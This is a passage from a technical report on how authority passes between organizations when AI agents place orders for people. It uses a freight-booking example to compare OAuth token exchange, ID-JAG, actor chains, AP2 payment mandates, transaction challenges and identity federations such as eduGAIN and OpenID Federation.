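| Whether Maya works at Alder | Birch's word, if the identifier implies it |
| Whether Alder's server approved anything | Nothing it can verify |
| Whether Birch's server left out a limit | Nothing |

Schwenkschuster and colleagues let each authorization server add, remove or change claims. This is useful because the same person may have different identifiers at two companies, and some data may need to be kept from the next company. Birch's server could replace Maya's address with a customer number to keep a client's staff private. It could drop her €4,000 ceiling because the figure would help Cedar work out Birch's margin. It could also add a permission to dispatch the truck at once. A later section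 covers this rewriting in detail. Cedar cannot tell an honest edit from an invention. If Birch's server made Maya up, the grant would have the same form as the one shown above, and its signature would still verify.

A list of earlier actors wouldn't solve this. Birch's server could nest Alder's agent inside the act claim, but Birch would be the only source for that entry, and Cedar isn't allowed to base its decision on it.

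Cedar's server must also deny a grant whose subject it can't identify, and it has no record of Maya. Cedar could create an account for every unknown user Birch names. More likely, Birch and Cedar would agree to put Birch or a Birch account number in the subject field. The exchange would then always succeed, but Cedar would have a properly signed grant that doesn't name a human.

The second exchange is harder because Birch's server signs a statement about Maya based only on Alder's grant, whereas Alder's server has authenticated her as Alder's own employee. Cedar might reasonably trust Birch's server's statements about Birch's dispatchers and still want better evidence about Maya. The abstract of the chaining draft describes extending the chain to more domains by using the same protocol at every boundary. The messages do follow the same protocol, but each exchange replaces the previous issuer's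 signature with a new one.

One of the draft's use cases avoids this difficulty. A home security company wants to show a customer's camera feed on its dashboard, and the camera maker must be able to verify independently that an authorized user approved the request. Unlike Maya, who has no account at Cedar, this user already has an account with the camera maker.

ID-JAG doesn't readily fill the gap either. Parecki and colleagues say that a grant made for Birch must not be reused at another authorization server. Birch could ask Alder's identity provider for a new grant, but it would need Maya's sign-in assertion, which it normally doesn't have. A copy forwarded to Birch would fail, because the identity provider has to check that the assertion was made for the program presenting it. Even a new grant would help only if Cedar already accepted Alder's identity provider for single sign-on.

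Inside Birch's own systems, transaction tokens may preserve more of the order's context. These tokens stay within one trust domain. DeCock describes a proposal to exchange a transaction token for a reduced grant when a request leaves the company.

### Continuing a chain after the user has gone

McGuinness proposes a way for services further down a chain of calls to obtain a grant without the user's credential. In his example, an expense application calls an expense service, which calls a travel service, which needs to call a booking service. Different vendors run these, but one customer's employees use them all, and each service accepts that customer's identity provider. When the travel service needs to make its call, the employee may have closed her laptop, and the service doesn't have her sign-in assertion, which stayed with the expense application.

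Under the proposal, the identity provider records a set of limits when it issues the first grant, including the user, how she signed in, which services the chain may reach and with which scopes, how many actors the chain may include, and when the chain ends. It stores these limits under a long random number called the chain identifier. The services pass this identifier along outside their ordinary tokens, and knowing it does not give anyone permission.

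When the travel service needs the next grant, it obtains an Identity Continuation Assertion from a party that the identity provider trusts to issue one. The assertion contains the chain identifier and the list of actors but does not name the user. It lasts at most 300 seconds, can be used only once, and works only if the travel service proves it has the associated key. The identity provider looks up the chain, confirms that the booking service is within the recorded limits, finds the employee's identifier at that service, and issues a new ID-JAG.

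This improves on rewriting for services that share an identity provider. The same issuer signs every grant about the user, so the booking service doesn't have to rely on the travel service to identify her. A compromised service can't reach a destination or obtain a scope outside the original limits. If the employer ends the chain, no service can obtain another grant, but existing access tokens work until they expire or the service that issued them revokes them.

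The freight chain doesn't meet the proposal's central condition because Birch and Cedar would both have to accept Alder's identity provider, and Cedar has never dealt with Alder. The recorded limits also prevent a service from being added to the permitted destinations after the chain has started. Alder would therefore have to list Cedar before Birch had chosen a carrier, even though Alder pays Birch to make that choice. Alder could list every plausible carrier in advance, but that would make the limit much looser. Each grant would also be visible to Alder's identity provider, and brokers don't always want their customers to know which carriers they use.

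The proposal is one author's individual draft from June 2026, with an expiry date of 9 December.

### Arrangements that must exist first

None of these methods lets two strangers establish trust by exchanging messages. They extend relationships that people at the companies have already set up.

| Arrangement | Between Alder and Birch | Between Alder and Cedar |
|---|---|---|
| The receiver knows the issuer's public keys and accepts its authority to issue grants | Staff can set this up when the account opens | Missing |
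| The receiver can match the named user to somebody it recognizes | Possible through single sign-on or a customer record | Missing |
| The receiver has registered the calling program, if it requires this | Birch already registers Alder's agent | Missing |
| Both sides give the claims the same meaning | They have to agree on this in advance | Missing |

In the first arrangement, Birch can get Alder's keys from a file that Birch's administrator loads by hand, or from a web address where Alder publishes its current keys. Either way, Birch accepts Alder's server as a trust anchor for statements about Alder's employees.

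For ID-JAG, registration also involves the identity provider. It must include in each grant the client ID that the receiving server uses for the program, so it needs a record of every such ID. Companies usually exchange these IDs outside the protocol. A program can avoid this bookkeeping by using a web address it controls as its client ID, because the same ID then works everywhere.

A grant can pass every technical check even if the two organizations don't agree on what it means, so this agreement is easy to overlook. Schwenkschuster and colleagues give "transaction limit: $10,000" as an example of a claim that a bank might send to a payment company, but they leave the parties to decide how to represent such claims. If Alder sends Birch a limit of 4,000, Birch has to know whether it covers one shipment or all of Maya's orders that day.

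An outsider may not even be able to find out which arrangements exist. A server can publicly advertise that it supports ID-JAG, but Parecki and colleagues forbid it to list the issuers it accepts in that notice, since the list could reveal its business relationships. It may privately tell a program which issuers it accepts, once the program has authenticated itself. This helps programs that Cedar has already registered, but Alder's agent is not registered with Cedar.

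Cedar could fill in the right-hand column by setting up keys, accounts and definitions with Alder directly. It would then have to do the same for every shipper whose freight a broker might offer. If Birch has 300 clients, Cedar could have to install and update 300 sets of keys, most of them for companies that may never send it a load.

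## Choosing between the caller's word and proof from the user

Birch's authorization server can send Cedar a grant that names Maya, but the only signature on it is Birch's. Cedar can respond in three ways:

- It can believe Birch. This is hop-by-hop trust, in which each organization relies on the word of the one immediately before it.
- It can require a signed record that goes back to Alder or to Maya herself. This is end-to-end authorization, because Cedar can verify for itself what the originating user approved.
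- It can have somebody ask Maya again just before the truck leaves.

### Relying on Birch's word

A dishonest Birch can make Cedar believe almost anything about Alder's order. It can invent Maya, change the order from one truck to two, or leave out a limit she set. Even if Birch is honest, an attacker who controls its authorization server can send orders in the name of any of its clients, and every signature will verify.

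Cedar has little work to do. It stores Birch's public keys, its contract with Birch and a copy of each grant, and it checks one signature, the audience and the expiry time. Cedar contacts nobody during the check, so the delay is negligible, and Alder learns about Cedar only if Birch tells it.

### Checking a record that starts at Alder

If Alder signs the order and Cedar has Alder's real key, Birch can't invent an order or change the signed terms. Birch can still withhold the record, or show the same genuine order to both Cedar and a rival carrier. Each would see an unused order for one truck. Cedar can keep a list of the orders it has accepted, but it can't see the rival's list, so Maya's limit of one shipment still depends partly on Birch.

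Cedar has to store more: Alder's key or a reliable way to find it, a recent list of withdrawn authorizations, the IDs of used records, and the records themselves in case of a dispute. It also verifies every signature in the chain and checks that no step grants more than the step before it.

If Cedar uses stored keys and lists, this check adds little delay and reveals nothing to Alder. Cedar could instead ask Alder's server about each order as it arrives. *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) gives three reasons to avoid that: the call takes time, the booking fails if Alder's server is down, and Alder learns when and where its agent's authority is used.

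Proposals for such a record differ mainly in who signs it and what the signature covers.

### Actor chains

In ordinary token exchange, a recipient may log the earlier actors in a token but may not base access on them. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, propose rules that would allow it to do so. Each token names the set of rules it follows and carries a random ID that stays the same for the whole workflow. The earlier actors that the token discloses then count as authoritative, so Cedar could require that Alder's agent started the chain before accepting a booking from Birch's agent.

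The draft offers two kinds of evidence. In its "declared" profiles, the authorization server asserts that the chain is correct. If that server is Birch's, the format is tidier, but Cedar again has only Birch's word.

In the "verified" profiles, each agent also signs a step proof. Alder's agent signs a statement that it is acting toward Birch in this workflow. When Birch's agent calls Cedar, it signs another that covers the accepted history, the actors it can see and its own target. The token carries a running cryptographic commitment to these proofs, which exposes a removed or reordered step. It doesn't contain the proofs, so they can be checked later only if somebody has kept them.

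Birch may not want to reveal its clients. With either kind of evidence, a token can disclose the full chain, a selected part of it, or only the current actor. Disclosing only the current actor protects Birch's client list, but Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't enough for decisions that depend on the path.

The verified profiles leave two gaps that matter to Cedar. First, only the agents sign, not Maya. Second, a step proof has no standard field for the terms of an order. It shows who acted toward whom, must identify the recipient, and may add a narrower resource or a request number. Birch's agent could therefore take its proper place in a valid chain and still ask for two trucks.

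The chain is also weaker evidence of Maya's identity than it appears. An authorization server in another domain may replace her identifier with a local one, and the chain contains no cryptographic proof that both identifiers refer to the same person.

*OAuth Actor Receipts* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses the same dependence on the latest issuer with signed receipts for earlier hops. In a companion draft by McGuinness, each actor signs a proof of its own participation and its target, and each proof commits to those before it. The recipient finds the actors' keys through existing trust relationships, so Cedar would still need a prior reason to accept Alder's key.

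### Delegation credentials

*Cross-Domain AuthZ Information sharing for Agents* (Diaconu, Yannuzzi and colleagues, 2026) puts an agent's permissions in a verifiable credential, a signed statement that an issuer gives to a holder, who can show it to others. Alder would issue one to its purchasing agent and attach it to the agent description that Alder publishes at a web address.

The credential states what the agent may do and whether it may delegate any of those permissions. By default, it may not. Alder can permit delegation up to a given number of steps, list the domains to which its agent may or may not delegate, and mark permissions that must never be delegated outside Alder.

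Each delegation produces a record with eight required fields: the IDs of the two agents, the domains that issued their credentials, the time, the permissions granted, the expiry time, and a fingerprint that ties the record to the chain so far. None of these identifies Maya, so Cedar could trace the order to Alder's agent but would have to ask Alder which employee gave the instruction.

Birch's agent gets only the permissions that appear in all four of the following sets. The entries are invented.

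| Set | Permissions |
|---|---|
| What Alder's agent may delegate | quote, book, track |
| What Birch's agent may do under its own credential | quote, book, cancel |
| What Alder's agent delegated for this job | book, track |
| What Cedar's policy allows for such a delegation | quote, book |

The result is "book". In set notation, the effective scope is *D* ∩ *B* ∩ *G* ∩ *P*, with one letter for each row. Adding another agent to the chain can restrict the scope further but can never add a permission. The calculation is valid only if Alder, Birch and Cedar mean the same thing by "book".

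One of the draft's use cases describes a company that verifies a partner's agent without setting up a federation with every partner. But the security rules require Cedar's authorization server to accept credentials only from domains on an explicitly configured list, and Diaconu and colleagues forbid the server to trust a domain just because the signature verifies. Cedar can add Alder to its list without Alder's involvement, which is easier than a mutual agreement, but somebody at Cedar still has to decide to add it before the first order.

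The published web address is also a weak point, because an attacker who controls it can take over the agent's identity at every company that relies on the address.

Privacy is another drawback. If Alder's agent has the same ID everywhere, each carrier can build a profile of Alder's shipments, and Alder can't stop it. Selective disclosure, which lets a holder show only parts of a credential, reduces the problem. The draft recommends it but doesn't require it.

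### Purchase mandates

The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, comes closer to a signed version of Maya's instruction. Google announced in *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that it was transferring the protocol to the alliance, an industry association that develops open standards. Version 0.2 appeared on 28 April 2026, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*, and two FIDO working groups are continuing to standardize the protocol.

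AP2 uses two linked documents. A Checkout Mandate covers what the user is buying, and a Payment Mandate covers the payment for it. Each has a matching receipt, and the parties can use the mandates and receipts as evidence in a dispute.

When the user is present, the mandate covers a finished checkout. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) requires the checkout mandate to contain the merchant's full response, including the merchant's signature, and the signature on the mandate covers all of this. If Birch quoted Alder €3,900 and later claimed €4,300, the two signed figures wouldn't match.

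Version 0.2 added payments made while the user is absent. The user signs "open" mandates in advance, which contain constraints instead of a finished checkout. Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained*, a vendor's guide, lists allowed merchants and acceptable items among these constraints. The agent then assembles a purchase, the merchant signs the resulting checkout, and the agent picks an open mandate whose constraints the checkout meets. Older descriptions refer to "intent" and "cart" mandates, but FARIGATE, a project that builds software to check mandates, notes that version 0.2 uses open and closed ones instead.

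An open mandate suits Maya, who gave an instruction and went back to work. It could let her agent buy one refrigerated shipment from Birch for at most €4,000. Depending on the setup, she may not sign it herself. Under the "Trusted Agent Provider" model in AP2's *Flow Examples*, the agent provider's key replaces the user's. A valid signature then shows that the provider vouches for Maya's approval, which is weaker evidence than a signature from a key that only she controls.

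AP2 also requires the shopping agent itself to avoid double-spending. A seller worried about a compromised agent would want a check that doesn't depend on that agent.

The larger obstacle for Cedar is that a purchase mandate goes to the seller. Alder buys from Birch, so Maya's mandate would name Birch as the merchant. Birch then buys carriage from Cedar in a separate sale, at a price Maya never sees. Birch could show Cedar her mandate as background, but it wouldn't authorize Cedar's sale unless the parties had designed it to cover both sales.

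### Asking Maya before the truck leaves

In the A2A pause, Cedar's €600 cancellation charge would reach Maya only as two agents described it. Rosomakho, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge*, have the service itself write the question and sign it. Decoded, Cedar's challenge might look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://booking.cedar.example",
  "aud": "https://auth.alder.example",
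  "iat": 1791450300,
  "exp": 1791450600,
  "jti": "c81f-4402",
  "txn": "cedar-20931",
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "freight_dispatch",
    "shipments": 1,
    "cancellationCharge": {"currency": "EUR", "amount": "600.00"}
  }],
  "reason": "The shipper must accept this charge before dispatch."
}
```

The approval then works as follows:

1. Birch's agent requests the truck and indicates in a header that it can handle a challenge.
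2. Cedar's booking service decides that the agent's current token isn't enough and returns the signed challenge.
3. Birch's agent passes the challenge unchanged to Alder's agent, which passes it to Alder's approval app.
4. The app checks Cedar's signature, the expiry time and the authorization server named in "aud". It may show Maya the details at this point.
5. The app sends the challenge to Alder's authorization server, which repeats the checks, decides whose approval the charge requires, and obtains it.
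6. The app asks for the result every few seconds until there is one.
7. Alder's server issues an access token that contains the transaction number and the approved details.
8. The token travels back to Birch's agent, which repeats its request to Cedar.
9. Cedar compares the token with its own challenge and dispatches the truck.

Birch can refuse to pass the challenge on, or pass it on with a misleading explanation, for example that no other carrier is free on Thursday. It can't change the €600 or use the approval for a different booking. Alder's server may approve less than is requested in the challenge, but never more. Rosomakho and colleagues require the app and the server to rely on the signed challenge and to treat an agent's description of it as advisory at most.

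All of this depends on the "aud" field, where Cedar has to name an authorization server that it trusts to obtain the approval. If Cedar names Birch's server, Birch decides who approves, so Cedar is still relying on Birch's word. If it names Alder's, Cedar must already have a reason to trust that server. Alder's server must also recognize Cedar, because it has to reject challenges from services it doesn't know. The method therefore requires an existing relationship between Alder and Cedar, which they don't have.

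Cedar needs its own signing key, Alder's public keys and a list of open challenges. If it wants each approval to work only once, it also has to record which transaction numbers Birch's agent has already used. Alder learns Cedar's name, the time of the booking and whatever terms Cedar puts in the challenge.

The delay depends on how fast a person answers. By default, the app waits at least five seconds between polls. In the draft's examples, the challenge and the pending request each expire after five minutes and the token after two, so Birch's agent has to start again if the person takes more than five minutes to answer. The draft permits Alder to have a policy system approve such charges at any hour, but the charges would then be approved without anyone asking Maya.

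### Reece's ten requirements

Reece wrote the August 2026 draft for an IETF working group on the identity of software that runs across several systems. The draft is an individual submission and doesn't represent the group's position. Reece may also have a financial interest. A 30 July disclosure on the IETF Datatracker, the IETF's public document database, lists Reece as the holder of, or applicant for, a patent connected to the requirements section of the previous revision.

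The draft doesn't choose a mechanism. It lists what a mechanism should provide, with R8 and R9 worded as recommendations and the rest as obligations. Applied to Cedar, the list reads roughly as follows:

- R1, narrowing at each step: every organization may pass on only part of the authority it received, and Cedar can verify this from what it receives.
- R2, verification across organizations: Cedar can verify authority from Alder without a prior agreement between the two about this interaction.
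- R3, no call back: Cedar can decide without contacting Alder while the request waits.
- R4, proof of possession: Cedar can confirm that the caller controls the key to which the authority is tied, so a stolen copy is useless.
- R5, a constant user: Cedar can verify that no intermediary has changed whom the chain acts for.
- R6, two permissions: the action goes ahead only if both the agent's authority and the user's own rights allow it.
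- R7, revocation: Cedar can check offline that a withdrawal is genuine, and can refuse if its information is too old.
- R8, audit: each organization keeps a record that resists undetected changes, and the records fit together.
- R9, existing formats: the mechanism works over the identity and messaging systems already in use.
- R10, human approval at the time of action: the authority can mark certain actions as needing fresh approval from an accountable person, and no intermediary can remove the mark. The approval covers one exact action and works at most once.

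R2 is less demanding than it sounds. Reece distinguishes obtaining a key for an unknown company from confirming that the key belongs to that company. Software can obtain the key, for instance by using public directories. Confirming who owns it always requires an initial act of trust, but Cedar has to do this only once if Alder signs each new key with the old one.

R10 has the most detailed rules, and they cover failures that a simple "use once" rule would miss. Suppose Maya has approved a truck for Thursday, and Birch's agent presents her approval with a request for Friday. Cedar must refuse, but it mustn't mark the approval as used. Otherwise an attacker could use up valid approvals by submitting requests that don't quite match them, and Cedar's records would show only correct refusals.

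The opposite problem arises when Cedar dispatches the truck but its reply gets lost. A second request with the same approval must not produce a second truck, so Cedar has to find out what happened to the first request.

The table compares Cedar's three choices. The middle column applies when Alder signs the order and each organization signs its own step. The last column applies when a transaction challenge names Alder's server.

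| Requirement | Birch's word | Signed record from Alder | Asking Maya again |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, narrowing | No | Yes, if each step states its limits | Partly: the token can't exceed the challenge, but earlier steps stay hidden |
| R2, across organizations | No, Cedar has nothing from Alder to verify | Partly: Cedar needs Alder's key and a reason to accept it | No, unless Cedar and Alder's server already recognize each other |
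| R3, no call back | Yes | Yes, with stored keys and lists | Partly: Cedar can check the token offline but has to wait for it |
| R4, possession | Optional | Depends on the format | Recommended for high-impact actions |
| R5, constant user | No | Yes, if Alder's signature covers Maya's name and reaches Cedar intact | Partly: the approver may be somebody else |
| R6, two permissions | Partly: Cedar can check only Birch's agent | Yes, if the record covers both | Yes, if Alder's server checks Maya's rights |
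| R7, revocation | Only for Birch's own credentials | Only with a signed, dated list | Partly: the approval is minutes old, but Cedar has no list |
| R8, audit | Depends on Birch | Yes, if everyone keeps the proofs | Partly: one number links the challenge and token |
| R9, existing formats | Yes | Mostly, with new fields | Mostly, with a new server address for approvals |
| R10, human approval | No | Only with a separate approval of the exact booking | Partly: software may approve, and the rule to ask is Cedar's own |

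None of the three passes every test. A signed record and a fresh question to the user work well together, because the record traces the order's path and the question confirms the last, most consequential step. *A Layered Requirements Mapping for Cross-Organization Agent Delegation* (Rampalli, 2026) examines a similar pairing, a delegation chain with a separate authorization from a named human, against the nine requirements of the time. The pairing keeps possession of a key, delegated authority and human approval as separate inputs to the decision.

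R10 is also hard to meet in practice. Reece includes reports from the makers of EMILIA and OASNT, which meet large parts of it, but neither system carries the "ask a human" mark inside the delegated authority. OASNT leaves the rule to the receiving service, as Cedar's challenge does. Cedar would still ask if it were careful, but Alder couldn't count on that. Reece also reports an implementation of all ten requirements but leaves the details to later documents, so outsiders can't yet assess that claim.

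### What a valid signature leaves open

Even if Cedar receives a perfect record, with Maya's signature on the exact booking, she may not have understood what she signed. Reece distinguishes between proof that an approval is tied to a particular text, that a screen displayed that text, and that the person understood it. Cryptography can provide the first, and a system may be able to establish the second separately, but no signature provides the third. OASNT, for example, records a fingerprint of the exact bytes it displayed. That would show that Maya's screen said "€600 cancellation charge", but not that she realized the charge applied from the moment she tapped "approve".

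Her agent may also have misunderstood her. Maya said "at most €4,000", but the agent might draft an open mandate that allows €4,000 for carriage plus Birch's fee. If she signs it without noticing, every later check will accept the wrong limit.

Asking Maya again helps only if the question includes the fact she needs to decide. Cedar's challenge can show her its own price of, say, €3,500, and she would reasonably accept it. But Cedar doesn't know Birch's €600 fee, so it can't show her that the total is €4,100. A question about the total has to come from Birch or from Alder's own systems.

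An agent may also hold credentials outside the signed record. Suppose Birch's agent still has an old API key for Cedar's booking system. It could present Maya's mandate to book one truck in the new system and use the key to book two more. The mandate would be valid but wouldn't restrict those two bookings.

Reece's requirements assume that the agent has no other such route. If it may have one, Reece wants the verifier to report that the record is valid but that the verifier can't tell whether the record governed the action. The problem is worse if an agent logs in with Maya's own password, because no signed document can then prove that she and the agent were separate parties to the approval.

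Cedar can close part of this gap by disabling old keys and requiring a signed record for every booking an agent makes. It first has to distinguish agents from people who use the same login.

### When Birch's word is enough

End-to-end proof has commercial costs. Birch could hide Maya's ceiling from Cedar to protect its margin, but then Cedar couldn't verify that the booking stayed within it. A transaction challenge would show Alder which carrier Birch chose and perhaps the carrier's price, and Alder might book directly with that carrier next time.

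Relying on Birch's word is also simpler, so it should break less often. Cedar maintains only one company's keys and has one company to call when something looks odd. If Cedar checked signed records instead, a missing key or an out-of-date revocation list could stop a legitimate truck.

Responsibility is also clearer if Birch orders in its own name. Cedar invoices Birch, and Birch and Alder resolve any mistake in Alder's instructions. A mandate from Maya could make this less clear, because Birch might argue that Cedar had checked and accepted her authority.

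Cedar may not need proof from Maya. The buyer is usually the company, and Alder would still want its truck if Maya left the day before. Reece defines the principal as a human "or other ultimately-accountable entity", which could include Alder itself. Rosomakho and colleagues also allow an organization to give the approval. For many orders, Cedar would learn all it needs about the client from Alder's signature as a company, which wouldn't expose an employee's name to every carrier.

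These arguments are strongest when a bad order costs money that Birch can repay, and much weaker when it harms somebody outside the contract between Birch and Cedar. A thief in control of Birch's agent could send a real Cedar truck to Alder's warehouse and have the load delivered to an address the thief chose. Birch's good payment record wouldn't prevent this, but Cedar could prevent it by checking for Alder's signature on the pickup and the delivery address, provided it had Alder's key.

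Cedar can reasonably take Birch's word for an ordinary quote or booking that Birch pays for. It should ask for Alder's signature before collecting Alder's goods, and for a new approval from Alder if the destination changes while the truck is on the road.

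## Joining an identity federation

Cedar would have to install keys for each of Birch's clients before it could check their signed orders, and every other carrier Birch uses would have to do the same. If every pair among 100 freight companies made a separate agreement, there would be 100 × 99 ÷ 2 = 4,950 agreements, and the next company would add 100 more. In an identity federation, each company enrolls once with an operator that all of them accept, so 100 companies need 100 enrollments and the next company adds one.

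Universities have worked this way for more than 20 years. InCommon, which Internet2 operates, is the main federation for research and education in the United States. It supports over 1,000 organizations, according to Internet2's *22 Research and Education Leaders Join InCommon Steering and Advisory Committees*. Its members include companies and government bodies as well as universities. They can reach more than 6,000 services (InCommon, 2025).

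eduGAIN connects national federations to one another. In its 15th year it had 84 member federations and more than 10,000 identity and service providers, according to an anniversary article, GÉANT's *eduGAIN*. GÉANT, the European research network organization, operates the service. Kremers, Sidorova and colleagues (2026), in *Report on Trust and Identity Services, Enabling Communities and Incubator*, give a breakdown for the end of 2025: 6,202 identity providers and 3,906 service providers, the services that people log in to. Connecting every one of the first group to every one of the second separately would take about 24 million arrangements.

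### From enrollment to login

Suppose a physicist at Umeå University in Sweden wants to read a wiki run by an American research project. The university belongs to SWAMID, the Swedish federation, and the project belongs to InCommon. When each organization joined, its federation's operator checked it and added its server to a file called metadata. Each entry lists the server's ID, web addresses, public keys and contacts. Most of these federations use SAML (Security Assertion Markup Language), a standard for login statements that is older than OAuth.

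Each federation signs its file and gives it an expiry date. North Macedonia's federation, for example, created one on 30 October 2025 that expired eight days later, according to eduGAIN's technical site. A short lifetime limits how long a service can keep relying on the key of a member that has left. eduGAIN collects these files, checks them against its technical rules and publishes a combined, signed version.

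The physicist opens the wiki and picks her university from a list. The wiki sends her browser to Umeå's login page, so the wiki never receives her password. Umeå's server then signs an assertion, a statement addressed to the wiki with attributes such as her name, email address and staff status. The wiki verifies the signature with Umeå's key from the metadata and applies its own rules to decide whether she may enter. Neither federation's operator takes part in the login.

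### What each member may vouch for

The metadata also lists the internet domains that each identity provider may use in its users' identifiers. Umeå's listed domain is umu.se, so the wiki should accept "anna@umu.se" from Umeå's server and reject "anna@stanford.edu". An attacker who takes over Umeå's server can impersonate people at Umeå but not at Stanford.

In the earlier freight example, Birch's authorization server sent Cedar a grant for maya@alder.example. Under this rule, Birch could vouch only for birch.example, so Cedar would have to reject that grant. The rule would stop Birch from inventing a buyer at Alder, but it would also stop Birch from passing on a real buyer's name without Alder's signature.

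Entity categories are labels in the metadata that stand for agreed sets of rules. REFEDS, which represents research and education federations, maintains the common ones. The Research and Scholarship label marks services that support research or teaching. An identity provider that supports the label agrees to send those services a small standard set of attributes, including a name, an email address and a user identifier. Another label marks services whose operators have committed to follow a data protection code, and newer ones cover services that need only a pseudonym or no identifier.

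Assurance levels describe how well the home organization knows the user. Under the REFEDS framework, an identity provider can indicate how carefully it checked the user's identity, whether it ever reassigns an old identifier to a new person, and how soon it updates its records when somebody leaves. A supercomputing center might require a high level of assurance even though a wiki wouldn't.

Sirtfi, the Security Incident Response Trust Framework for Federated Identity, covers what happens after a break-in. An organization that adopts it commits to patching its systems, keeping logs, publishing a security contact and helping other members investigate. The contact matters because an American service may be the first to notice misuse of a Swedish university account, which only the university can lock. Organizations generally assess their own compliance, so a Sirtfi label does not show that anyone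 has audited them.

### Missing attributes and uneven checks

Our physicist may log in and still be unable to use the wiki, because Umeå's server sends no name or email address. Universities withhold such attributes for privacy reasons, or because nobody has configured the server to release them to a new service. Kremers and colleagues call this one of the biggest barriers services face.

The labels have only partly helped. At the end of 2025, 463 services had the Research and Scholarship label, and 2,125 identity providers, about 34% of those in eduGAIN, supported it. The other identity providers may still release enough information, but a service can't rely on them to do so.

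Security commitments are also patchy. Of the 10,126 registered servers that Kremers and colleagues counted for these measures, 44.6% listed a security contact, 41.4% linked to a privacy policy and 35% had adopted Sirtfi. eduGAIN planned to require a baseline level of assurance from every server but had not yet done so. By contrast, 81 of the 83 federations met the requirement for a security contact, which eduGAIN's incident team tests every year. A service with a problem can therefore almost always reach the Swedish federation, though perhaps not the right person at a particular university.

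These figures count only what institutions declare. A university may have an excellent security team but never have added the label, or it may have added the label and then stopped reading the mailbox. To a service, a signed login from a careful institution can therefore look much the same as one from a careless one. GÉANT's *eduGAIN The Next Generation*, a slide presentation, lists low predictability and diverse policies among the weaknesses.

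Services with more at stake add their own checks. The new access platform for EuroHPC, Europe's shared supercomputers, accepts university logins through a GÉANT service called MyAccessID. The platform also verifies users' passports and requires a second login factor.

### A chain of statements about Alder

OpenID Federation is a newer way to build such a federation. A verifier collects short signed statements about the organization it is dealing with, so the federation doesn't have to distribute one large metadata file. *OpenID Federation 1.0* (Hedberg, Jones and colleagues, 2026) defines the method for OpenID Connect and OAuth, but other protocols can use it too.

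Suppose the freight industry has a federation and Alder has joined it through a national shippers' association. The federation is the trust anchor, and the association is an intermediate authority. Cedar has also joined and already holds the federation's public keys. Four statements connect Alder to the trust anchor.

| Issuer | Subject | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | Alder | Its keys, its server details and the association's address |
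| Association | Alder | Alder's keys and any rules for Alder |
| Federation | Association | The association's keys and any rules for it and its members |
| Federation | Federation | The federation's own keys |

Cedar downloads the first statement from a fixed path on Alder's website and finds the association's address in it. It then gets the association's statement about Alder and the federation's statement about the association. Each statement's issuer must be the subject of the next statement, which must list a key that verifies the earlier statement's signature. The keys at the end of the chain must match the ones Cedar already holds, which it got securely outside the protocol. Cedar can't rely on the statements if the chain ends at an authority it doesn't recognize.

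If the association expels Alder and stops issuing statements about it, the chain fails once the last statement expires. One sample statement in the specification lasts seven days, so Cedar may accept an expelled member for several days if it keeps using a saved copy.

Cedar doesn't have to download anything while a truck is waiting. The specification allows most signed documents to include the chain in their header. Alder could sign Maya's order, attach the chain and send both to Birch, which could forward them to Cedar. Cedar could then verify that the key belongs to Alder without contacting Alder or the association. This would remove the main obstacle to signed orders, which was that Cedar had no reason to accept Alder's key.

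The order goes from Alder through Birch to Cedar, but Birch is not in this trust chain, which starts at Alder and goes up through the authorities that vouch for Alder. To verify Birch as well, Cedar needs a second chain that starts at Birch.

The association also becomes a valuable target. It tells Cedar which keys are Alder's, so a thief with the association's signing key could pass off their own key as Alder's and sign orders in Alder's name.

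### Policies, constraints and trust marks

The federation can set a metadata policy for everyone below it. The association can add its own policy for its members, but it can't cancel or loosen the federation's rules.

The federation's policy allows Alder's agent to prove its identity to an authorization server with either a signed token or a client certificate. If the association's policy allows a signed token or a shared password, Alder must use a signed token, because software combines the two lists by keeping only the methods that appear in both. If the association allowed only shared passwords, the lists would have no method in common and the whole chain would be invalid.

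The "add" operator works differently. It puts values into a member's metadata, and when two authorities use it, the result includes both sets. In an example by Hedberg and colleagues, the anchor adds its helpdesk's email address to every member's contacts and an intermediate adds another. Extra contacts are harmless, but for a list that matters more, such as permissions, the federation should also limit the allowed values with the "subset_of" operator, because an intermediate is not allowed to add anything outside that limit.

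A policy could restrict which scopes Alder's software may request anywhere in the federation. But the policy describes the software rather than a particular order, so it is poorly suited to expressing Maya's €4,000 limit.

The federation can also constrain the authorities below it:

- A path length limits how many intermediate authorities may stand between the federation and a member. A limit of zero would invalidate Alder's chain, because the association is in between. A limit of one would allow it but stop the association from handing the job to regional branches.
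- Naming constraints limit the web domains for which an authority may vouch. The federation could restrict the association to its members' listed domains, so a stolen association key couldn't be used to impersonate Cedar. The syntax comes from the certificate rules that the next section covers.
- Entity type constraints limit the roles members may play. The federation could let the association enroll client software but not authorization servers.

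The path length has no effect on the freight chain. Alder's order could pass through five brokers without adding one intermediate authority.

Trust marks serve the same purpose as the research federations' labels. A trust mark is a signed statement that a member meets a published set of requirements. Hedberg and colleagues give the example of a Sirtfi mark that SWAMID issues to a university. A freight federation might have one mark for insured carriers and another for licensed brokers. The trust anchor lists who may issue each kind of mark, and a mark's owner can authorize others to issue it.

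Cedar has to check that list before relying on a mark, because if the anchor leaves the list of issuers for a mark empty, anybody may issue it. A federation may also let members sign their own marks. If Birch signed its own "licensed broker" mark, the mark would be no better evidence than Birch's claim to be a licensed broker. A mark with no expiry date stays valid until somebody withdraws it, so Cedar should ask the issuer whether it is still active.

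### Current status and proposals for agents

Work on OpenID Federation began in 2016 as an attempt to bring eduGAIN to OpenID Connect, according to self-issued, a blog by one of the specification's contributors. The text of version 1.0 is dated 17 February 2026 and can no longer change. According to the OpenID Foundation's *OpenID Federation 1.0 Final Specification Approved*, 105 of the foundation's 425 members voted. Two 1.1 specifications separate the general rules from those for OpenID Connect, and self-issued describes them as together equivalent to 1.0.

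Developers have also tested whether their software works together. Jones, who coauthored the specification, lists 14 implementations at a Stockholm event in April 2025 and nine at one in Amsterdam in February 2026.

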